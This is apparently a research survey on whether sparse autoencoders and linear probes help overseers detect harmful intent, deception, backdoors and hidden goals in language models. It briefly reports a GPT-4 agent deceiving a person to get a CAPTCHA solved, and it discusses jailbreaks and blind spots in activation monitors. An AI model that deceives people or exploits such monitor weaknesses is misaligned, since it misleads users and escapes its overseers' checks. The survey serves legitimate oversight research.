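# Testing Unsupervised Interpretability Tools on Practical Oversight Tasks

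## The tools, the tasks and the terms of comparison

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some interpretability tools need labeled examples. A researcher collects examples, labels each one according to whether it contains the thing to look for, and fits a detector to the labels. Unsupervised tools search a model's internal activity for recurring patterns without using labels, and a person or another AI model works out afterwards what each pattern means. The best-known unsupervised tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed how to apply SAEs to language models.

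Such a tool is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so an SAE's patterns can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers mostly relied on proxy scores, which measure the tool itself, such as how closely its output matches the activity it describes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues for a harder test, in which researchers give the tool a real job and compare it with a baseline, a method that could do the same job more simply or with fewer resources. Much of the work since 2025 has done this, increasingly with jobs that an overseer would do. An overseer is a person or an automated system that checks whether a model is helping criminals, lying to its users or pursuing aims of its own.

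### What an overseer can read inside a model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That model has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per activation, and a final step converts the last vector into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. A message of 100 tokens therefore produces 4,800 activations, or about 7.7 million numbers, before the model begins its reply.

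An overseer might want to read a model's activations because what the model writes can mislead. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that even the reasoning many models write out before an answer does not always match the computation behind the answer. Monitoring the text can also be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who work on monitoring Google's Gemini models, note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second model of similar strength read every conversation could double the bill. The activations already exist, since the model computes them to answer, but they come with no labels for what each number represents.

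Five oversight tasks come up often. Detecting harmful intent means noticing that a user wants help with something dangerous, such as code to break into a hospital's network. This is hard because people who defend networks ask for very similar things. Detecting deception means catching a model that asserts something it has reason to think is false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a human with impaired vision.

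The remaining tasks concern flaws that a model picks up in training. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. For example, a model that grades essays might learn to reward length. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code until a request mentions one particular company, and then leave a security hole. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it, like a shopping assistant that steers customers to one brand and denies having a preference. Researchers rarely know everything about a flaw that arises by accident, so for many tests they train one into a model on purpose, which gives the investigation a known right answer.

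### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret an activation one number at a time. Cunningham and colleagues work from a possible explanation called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than an activation has numbers, so it stores each feature as a direction in the vector space, with many directions overlapping. This works only if few features are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set.

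An SAE is a small network that attempts this. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write it as an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers,

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

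The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ numbers, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation. Written out, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The columns form the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Latent $i$ is active on a token when $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$. Dictionaries are large: those in Gemma Scope run from about 16,000 latents to about a million, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on the activations of GPT-4.

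With so many latents the network could copy its input without finding any structure in it, so something has to force most of them to zero. Designers have used several rules for $\sigma$. The early SAEs used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and added a penalty on the total size of the latents to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|.$$

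The first term rewards faithful reconstruction, the second rewards sparsity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Gao and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty pulls every active latent towards zero, even those that should be large. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and discards the rest, which leaves reconstruction error as the main term of the loss. Lieberum and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold and sets the latent to zero below it. Their penalty counts the active latents and ignores their size. Unlike with TopK, the number of active latents can be higher on a complicated token than on a simple one.

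None of these losses includes a term for deception or harm. The SAE learns directions that help it reconstruct activations from ordinary text, and each latent is identified only by its index until it is labelled after training. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a typical labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they take 40 short excerpts that activate it, highlight the tokens responsible, and ask a language model to describe what the excerpts share. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to pick out which new excerpts activate the latent.

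One latent in their paper is active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. A label based only on the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly tends to be specific but fit only those excerpts, while one based on excerpts across all activation strengths can be too vague to use. Because the labels are guesses, an overseer who searches a dictionary by label can miss a latent that tracks something important but is mislabeled.

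### Linear probes

The standard rival to the SAE starts from the other end, with a concept already chosen and examples of it in hand. A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its components, $s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b$. It needs a set of activations $\mathbf{x}_i$ with labels $y_i$, where 1 means that the concept is present and 0 that it is absent. Two ways of finding the weights are common. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-s(\mathbf{x}_i)})$, and picks the weights that make the labels most probable, by minimising

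$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big],$$

usually with a further penalty on large weights. The other way needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of each class and takes the direction from one average to the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{-}.$$

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different probe directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the direction of truth partly overlaps with that of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference, which helps to separate the training examples but moves the probe away from the direction of truth, while the difference of means stays on it. When the new data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for the overlap by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

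A probe scores each token in a conversation, and the simplest way to get a single score is to average the token scores. Kramár and colleagues also study probes that learn which tokens to weight most, or that take the highest score, so that one dangerous line in a long document is not lost in the average.

A probe learns its concept only from labels, so how those labels are made matters. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio reuse a design from the research group Apollo Research. They present each of 306 true statements to a model twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The model's reply is identical in both cases and breaks off before the fact is complete ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"). The probe receives only the activations on the reply, because the instruction would reveal the label. Any difference between the two sets of activations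 should then reflect something like an intention to finish the sentence falsely, though it might also be a trace of having read the word "deceptive".

An SAE can also supply the inputs to a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues pass labelled activations through an SAE, keep the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes (16 or 128 in their main set-ups), and fit a logistic regression on those. The SAE is trained without labels, but the detector built on it needs them, as an ordinary probe does. Many tests of "SAEs against probes" compare this hybrid with a probe on the raw activations.

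### Other tools, and the baselines outside the model

nostalgebraist's logit lens, which requires no training, applies the model's own final step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which next tokens already score highest at that layer. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in plain language, such as whether a statement is true. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained several in *Activation Oracles* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

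Activation oracles are unsupervised only in a loose sense, since their training includes questions with known answers. For an overseer, the relevant test is whether anyone supplied labels for the property under investigation. Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, then ask them about secrets in models that were not part of that training, so the oracles count as unsupervised for that purpose.

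All of these are white-box tools. They read a model's activations, and some also change them. A black-box tool uses only inputs and outputs. The simplest black-box baseline is to give a language model the conversation and ask whether, say, the user is planning a cyberattack. Another is to question the suspect model directly or trick it. For example, one of the baselines used by Karvonen and colleagues has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is...". These methods need almost no preparation, and they improve as language models improve.

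### A concept already named, and one nobody has named

Arguments about SAEs often conflate two kinds of task that call for different comparisons. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the concept is an input or an output. In the first kind, the researcher starts with a known concept, for example to find texts that mention dogs or to make the model less sycophantic. In the second, the researcher looks for an unknown concept, such as one that predicts whether readers will click on a headline. The answer may be an idea as familiar as surprise, and it is unknown only in the sense that the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit the second kind of task better than the first.

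An overseer who can name a concept can usually write a prompt for it and collect labels to train a probe, so an SAE has to outperform both the prompt and the probe. If the concept hasn't been named, there is nothing to label and no one can train a probe. The SAE should then be compared with other methods that propose candidate concepts, such as a language model that reads many transcripts and suggests what is odd about them. The score has to reflect how many proposals are true and worth knowing. Once someone has named and confirmed a concept, the overseer can collect labels and train a probe to monitor for it.

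Several oversight tasks fall between the two. An auditor looking for a hidden goal can name the category but not the goal itself. The auditor can ask a model or an oracle directly whether the model has a secret aim, but building a probe for a specific aim, such as promoting one brand of shoe, requires someone to have thought of that possibility first.

### Scoring a detector

The commonest measure for named concepts is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

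$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[\, s(\mathbf{x}^{+}) > s(\mathbf{x}^{-}) \,\big],$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order of the scores counts, AUROC allows a fair comparison between detectors whose scores run on different scales, which is why Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy.

Besides ranking cases, a working monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The threshold determines both the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm) and the recall (the share of harmful cases that do). Harmful cases are rare, so the false positive rate has to be very low. If a service handles a million harmless conversations and a hundred harmful ones a day, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate and 80% recall gives its reviewers 10,000 false alarms and 80 true ones. Researchers therefore also report recall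 at a fixed false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, sets its thresholds so that 1% or 2% of neutral turns trigger the probe.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail on this measure. For example, a cyberattack detector might score 95% of harmless conversations below every attack and the other 5%, all from legitimate security testers, above every attack. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but its recall at a false positive rate of 1% would be zero, because any threshold high enough to exclude most of the testers' conversations would also exclude every attack.

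Both measures depend on the test data, and the difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Sometimes the shift is in form, as when Kramár and colleagues train probes on short prompts and test them on very long ones, or when Kantamneni and colleagues translate test sentences into another language or swap historical figures for cartoon characters. The shift is larger for deception, because researchers have few recorded lies from models in real use and must stage them. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on scenarios unlike the training pairs, including role-plays in which a character has a motive to lie.

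Unsupervised tools have a training distribution even though they use no labels. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of Gemma Scope on the base versions of Gemma 2, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, using text similar to the pretraining data. A dictionary trained this way may have no latent for a pattern that appears only when an assistant talks with a user. An overseer who finds no sign of such a pattern cannot tell whether it is absent from the model or only missing from the dictionary.

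## What reconstruction and readability scores miss

Researchers commonly evaluate SAEs with four proxies: variance explained, sparsity, loss recovered and automated readability. An SAE can score well on all four and still lack what an overseer needs.

### How the scores work

Variance explained measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

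$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert_2^2}.$$

The top of the fraction is the SAE's average squared error, and the bottom is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than that guess scores 0.

Sparsity, usually written $L_0$, is the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE can nearly always reconstruct better by using more latents, so researchers compare variance explained at equal $L_0$. They reasoned that if an activation is a sum of a few features, an SAE restricted to a few latents should need those features' directions to rebuild it.

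Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the model. A researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H$ is the model's prediction loss: $H_{\text{orig}}$ with the original activations, $H^*$ with the reconstructions, and $H_0$ with zeros in their place. If those losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is 0.95. The attraction is that variance explained ignores how errors affect the model's behaviour, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. A small error in a direction the model relies on can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

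Paulo and colleagues score their latent descriptions for automated readability, commonly reported as the share of new excerpts that a language model classifies correctly from the description. A readability score made sense because an overseer has to read latents to use them. However, a low score can come from either a confusing latent or a poor description of a clear one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, tries to avoid this problem by scoring latents without any description.

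### What a close reconstruction can leave out

Reconstruction error weights each part of an activation by its size, which may have little to do with its importance. For example, suppose an SAE has two dictionary directions, (1,0) and (0,1), and can use only one latent per token. Its closest reconstruction of the activation (3,1) is (3,0), which keeps 9 of the 10 units of squared length, or 90%, but erases the second component.

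Suppose that the first component reflects the topic of a conversation and the second is 1 when the model is about to lie and 0 otherwise. On the same topic, a lie then has the activation (3,1) and an honest reply has (3,0), but both have the reconstruction (3,0). A probe on the original activations separates the two perfectly (AUROC 1), while a detector that reads only the reconstructions must give both the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. More training would not help, because (3,0) is the best reconstruction available with one latent. Loss recovered may not expose the problem either. If the second component affects only one token in 100,000, losing it barely changes an average over ordinary text.

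Deshpande (2026) proves a more general version in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. Even in two dimensions, two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same sparsity while each preserves a signal that the other distorts. The effect also appears in GPT-2 small, on which Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs, one in the usual way and one with an extra loss term that rewards keeping the activation's linearly readable information. The second kind distorted the predictions of linear probes by about 11% less, averaged over many possible targets, but the usual SAE was better for some targets. The reconstruction errors within each pair differed by less than half a percent, so an overseer could not tell from them which SAE preserves a particular signal.

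In some models a few huge values make variance explained almost meaningless. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which such values, concentrated in a few tokens and a few components, stretch the data along a single direction. In the middle layers that direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Call its share $w$, and let $U$ stand for the fraction of variance an SAE leaves unexplained. Then

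$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}} \approx (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

because SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, $w$ is about 0.999. SAEs trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance in all the other directions, so the reported error understated the error on the rest by a factor of about 890.

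The same direction can mislead investigators about which latents matter. Investigators often delete each latent in turn and rank them by how much the model's predictions worsen. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. They attribute this to the many different combinations of latents that can rebuild the dominant direction. Each latent in a combination also points partly in other directions, and the parts in those other directions cancel out. Deleting one latent upsets the cancellation and worsens the model's predictions, so the latent looks important.

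Delisle and Tan propose a fairly simple remedy, which is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recur between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Many existing results are unaffected by the problem. The two Gemma 2 models, on which researchers have run many SAE tests, did not show the unstable rankings, and the published Gemma Scope dictionaries have nearly the same error with and without the dominant direction.

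### Known features and random dictionaries

A more direct check is to train SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations of 100 numbers each by summing about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so each SAE had the right size and sparsity. In the more realistic version of the test, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in about one in 300,000.

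All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, because a rare feature contributes little to the average error. This is bad for oversight, since a backdoor or a hidden goal may show up only rarely in ordinary text.

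When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, so SAE design matters a good deal. The test also made the features independent, which real features are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial test with correlated features and features nested inside broader ones, and again found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have poor latents. Artificial activations may differ from real ones in other ways, but they fit the theory behind SAEs, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a real model.

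For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The first kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values throughout training. The second let them move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the dictionary. The scores below are for one common design on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token.

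| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Concept accuracy from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to recognise a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the researchers change latents so that, for example, the model treats Paris as a city in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language spoken there. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on readability, and the version with limited movement scored 0.88.

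Korznikov and colleagues describe the partly random versions as matching the trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across all models and settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in 30 of 30 comparisons, at single-latent classification in 21 and at editing in 20. None of the baselines is wholly random. A fixed random dictionary still has a trained encoder, which decides when each latent is active. Dictionary directions that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points can still put 36% of their squared length into a new direction. When the researchers tightened that limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10%, the classification score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. A largely random dictionary achieves most of the gain from 0.5 to 0.72, so it would be wrong to credit an accuracy of 0.72 entirely to the learned dictionary.

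### Readable latents in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They then computed readability scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

In the largest model, the readability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. In most of the random models, a word enters the network as the same vector each time, and one possible explanation for their scores is that random layers preserve enough of that regularity for an SAE to find it. A latent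 that is active only on the word "password" is easy to describe, whether or not the model can use the concept.

The latents of trained and random models differed in a way that the readability score did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a growing variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. The score also separated trained from random models more clearly at the small size of 70 million parameters, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

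Readable latents might still be more useful in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three models. For each SAE, they steered the model with 100 latents that had readable descriptions, and a language model rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent.

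Readability and steering were only weakly correlated (Kendall's tau of 0.30). Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in very sparse SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents, and had disappeared or reversed by 520. When Wang and colleagues instead picked the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions, steering improved and the correlation fell to about zero. Steering is a different job from detection, so readability could still help an investigator who only reads latents. But the result shows that investigators can't assume a readable dictionary is useful for a particular job without testing it on that job.

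### Whether better proxies bring better tools

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAEs on a wider set of measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Of the eight measures, loss recovered and automated readability are the familiar proxies. Two others test how well single latents match labelled concepts, and another is the fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues later used. The remaining three test whether suppressing a few latents can remove knowledge of a subject such as biology, a shortcut in a biased classifier, or one class among several, without affecting the rest.

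One of the concept measures tests for absorption, a fault that the pressure for sparsity encourages. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can activate one fewer latent by using the "pig" latent to represent both concepts, which leaves the "mammal" latent inactive on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them but, for no apparent reason, not on the rest. In an oversight tool, the same fault could produce a latent that seems to track requests for malware but misses one kind of malware.

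Better proxy scores did not reliably mean better scores on the other measures. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries so that broad and narrow concepts each get latents. At the usual levels of sparsity, it reconstructed activations less well than TopK but came first on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries generally had better loss recovered and readability, but in most designs they had more absorption and were worse at isolating a concept in a few latents. A developer who relied on the proxies would have chosen the larger dictionary and rejected the Matryoshka design.

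Later work has weakened part of this evidence. Chanin (2026) audited six of the suite's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two, one for removing a shortcut and one for isolating one class among several. When many latents were deleted, both scores got worse the longer an SAE was trained. The shortcut test, at its standard setting, also ranked a perfect artificial dictionary below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. The Matryoshka SAE came first on five measures, including these two. Its lead on the other three stands, so the conflict with reconstruction remains, but less evidence supports it.

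SAEBench also provides little evidence about whether an overseer should use an SAE at all. Karvonen and colleagues designed it to rank SAEs against one another, and they note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so even the highest-ranked SAE could be a worse choice than a simpler method.

### The case for cheap scores

Someone developing an SAE has to choose a learning rate, a dictionary size, a sparsity level and a layer, and cannot run a full audit of a suspect model for every combination. Reconstruction error needs no labels and takes almost no computation beyond training. Even SAEBench, which has a wider range of measures, had to finish within one or two hours per SAE so that researchers could use it routinely. Proxies also help rule out failures, since an SAE that reconstructs badly has lost some information. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity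 and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

Scores that take little compute also vary less between training runs. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and could confidently distinguish the versions with only seven of 34 measurements, four of which were reconstruction measures. On many of the others, the best-scoring version changed with the random starting point. A score that sounds practical can therefore be a worse guide for small design choices than reconstruction error.

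Proxies can rank SAEs correctly even when the absolute scores are misleading. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench with 20 latents active. Variance explained ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, which would normally seem a modest spread, while the average similarity between true features and their closest latents ranged from 0.31 to 0.64. Both measures ranked the designs in the same order. But the Matryoshka SAE came last on both, after leading on much of SAEBench, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

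Reconstruction and readability scores seem reasonable for tuning SAEs and catching broken ones. They are more informative with controls, such as a partly random dictionary or a separate error figure for everything outside the dominant direction. But they can't show whether the finished tool helps an overseer.

### What a practical test needs

A practical test needs an outcome that someone can check without relying on the tool. In a test for deception, researchers need to know which answers were deceptive. In an audit, they need to know what flaw they trained into the model, or be able to confirm a suspected flaw by changing the input and seeing the behaviour change. A plausible label on a latent does not meet this standard, since latents from SAEs trained on random networks can also be given plausible labels.

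Researchers should also compare the tool with the best simple alternative and put the same effort into tuning both. Suppose they try three dictionary sizes and six sparsity levels and report the best of the 18 SAEs, but fit one linear probe with default settings. The SAE might score higher because it was selected from 18 candidates. A fair comparison would include a similar search over the probe's layers, penalties and ways of combining token scores, or, if the alternative is a prompted model, a similar number of prompts. A partly random SAE is a useful second baseline, because it shows how much of the result depends on what the dictionary learned.

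Held-out data, which nobody used to build or choose the detector, matter especially for SAEs because there are so many latents to choose from. If 65,536 latents switched on and off like fair coins, each would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching at least 18 of 20 labels, so around 13 would do so by luck. Those latents would look at least 90% accurate but fall to about 50% on new examples. Wang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their steering tests by choosing the steering strength on five instructions and scoring it on five others. For open-ended discovery, an investigator can form a hypothesis on one set of transcripts and test it on another.

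Held-out examples from the same source share its incidental patterns. If every deceptive example in a dataset is a role-play and every honest one is a trivia answer, a latent that detects role-play will pass the held-out test but miss a model that lies in a sales conversation. The test therefore also needs a distribution shift in topic, format or the reason for the behaviour, with the latents and alarm threshold chosen beforehand. Picking a latent because it works on the new data is a form of training on that data, even if the SAE was trained without labels.

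## Detecting harmful intent and other named concepts

Harmful intent is a good concept for a practical test because an overseer can name it and label examples in advance. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of SAEs and linear probes for detecting it. They expected linear probes to do better on familiar data, where labels are a large advantage, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar data.

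Smith and colleagues based their reasoning on overfitting, which happens when a detector learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. A linear probe on raw activations, also called a dense probe, can put weight on each of an activation's thousands of numbers, so it can pick up many faint cues, including misleading ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have latents for them. If so, a probe limited to those latents would be less likely to learn misleading cues.

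### The DeepMind experiment

The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They then made both kinds harder to recognise. They gave some harmful requests a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing, such as an instruction to play a cocky genius. They also placed alarming text inside harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words the text contained. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak got the model to comply.

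The training set had 4,046 prompts. The shifted test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including innocent ones that sound toxic. It also included two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks absent from the training data. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and 1,014 held-out prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the shifted test.

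Each SAE probe was k-sparse, a linear probe on $k$ latents chosen using the training labels. With one latent, the probe could not fit even the training data well. With between 5 and 20 latents, it separated familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the shifted test. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

One possible cause was that Google had trained the public Gemma Scope SAEs without replies written by the chat model. Smith and colleagues tried training new SAEs from scratch on chats and further training the existing ones on chats. Each approach closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no clear difference.

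The remaining gap could come from using too few latents or from information that the SAE never captured. To find out, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which draws on every active latent. For a single token, the score of a dense probe splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b = \big(\mathbf{w}^\top \hat{\mathbf{x}} + b\big) + \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

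A probe on the reconstruction has no access to the last term, which depends on the SAE's error. Losing that term lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the shifted test, or 0.039 after the further training on chats. On the shifted test, before that training, the dense probe misranked roughly one pair of prompts in 1,000, and the reconstruction probe about one in 20.

A limit on the number of latents can't explain that drop, because the reconstruction probe had no such limit. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed the loss. The k-sparse probes use only a small part of the information the SAE kept.

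Smith and colleagues also consider explanations unrelated to the SAE's accuracy. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since the label depends partly on the judgement of whoever writes the rules. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case using a short list of latents offers no protection against those cues. They suspect a mixture of causes, but their data can't separate them.

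The SAEs did help the researchers prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to fire on question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such formatting differences before the main comparison. The dense probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the final scores probably understate what the SAEs contributed.

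### How far the scores carry over

An AUROC of 0.999 is unusually high for a test under distribution shift. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a probe on Google's Gemma-3-27B that correctly classified 100% of prompts like its training data but only 16.5% of HarmBench prompts. DeepMind's training data may explain much of the difference, since it included disguised harmful requests and alarming but innocent ones, which a probe could not separate by vocabulary alone.

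The two results also use different measures, and the share of prompts classified correctly, unlike AUROC, depends on the alarm threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. On one independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An overseer who used such a probe without recalibrating its threshold could get many false alarms.

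The dense probe's lead over SAE probes has held up better than its near-perfect score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses whole datasets left out of training to test detectors of jailbreaks and similar attacks. Probes on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for SAE probes. At least one result favors SAE probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal information carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. SAEs may be better suited to detecting names and addresses than intent, but the comparison used private data, so outsiders can't easily check it.

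### A test on 113 datasets

To test whether SAE probes help across many concepts, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from recognising places in Manhattan to guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

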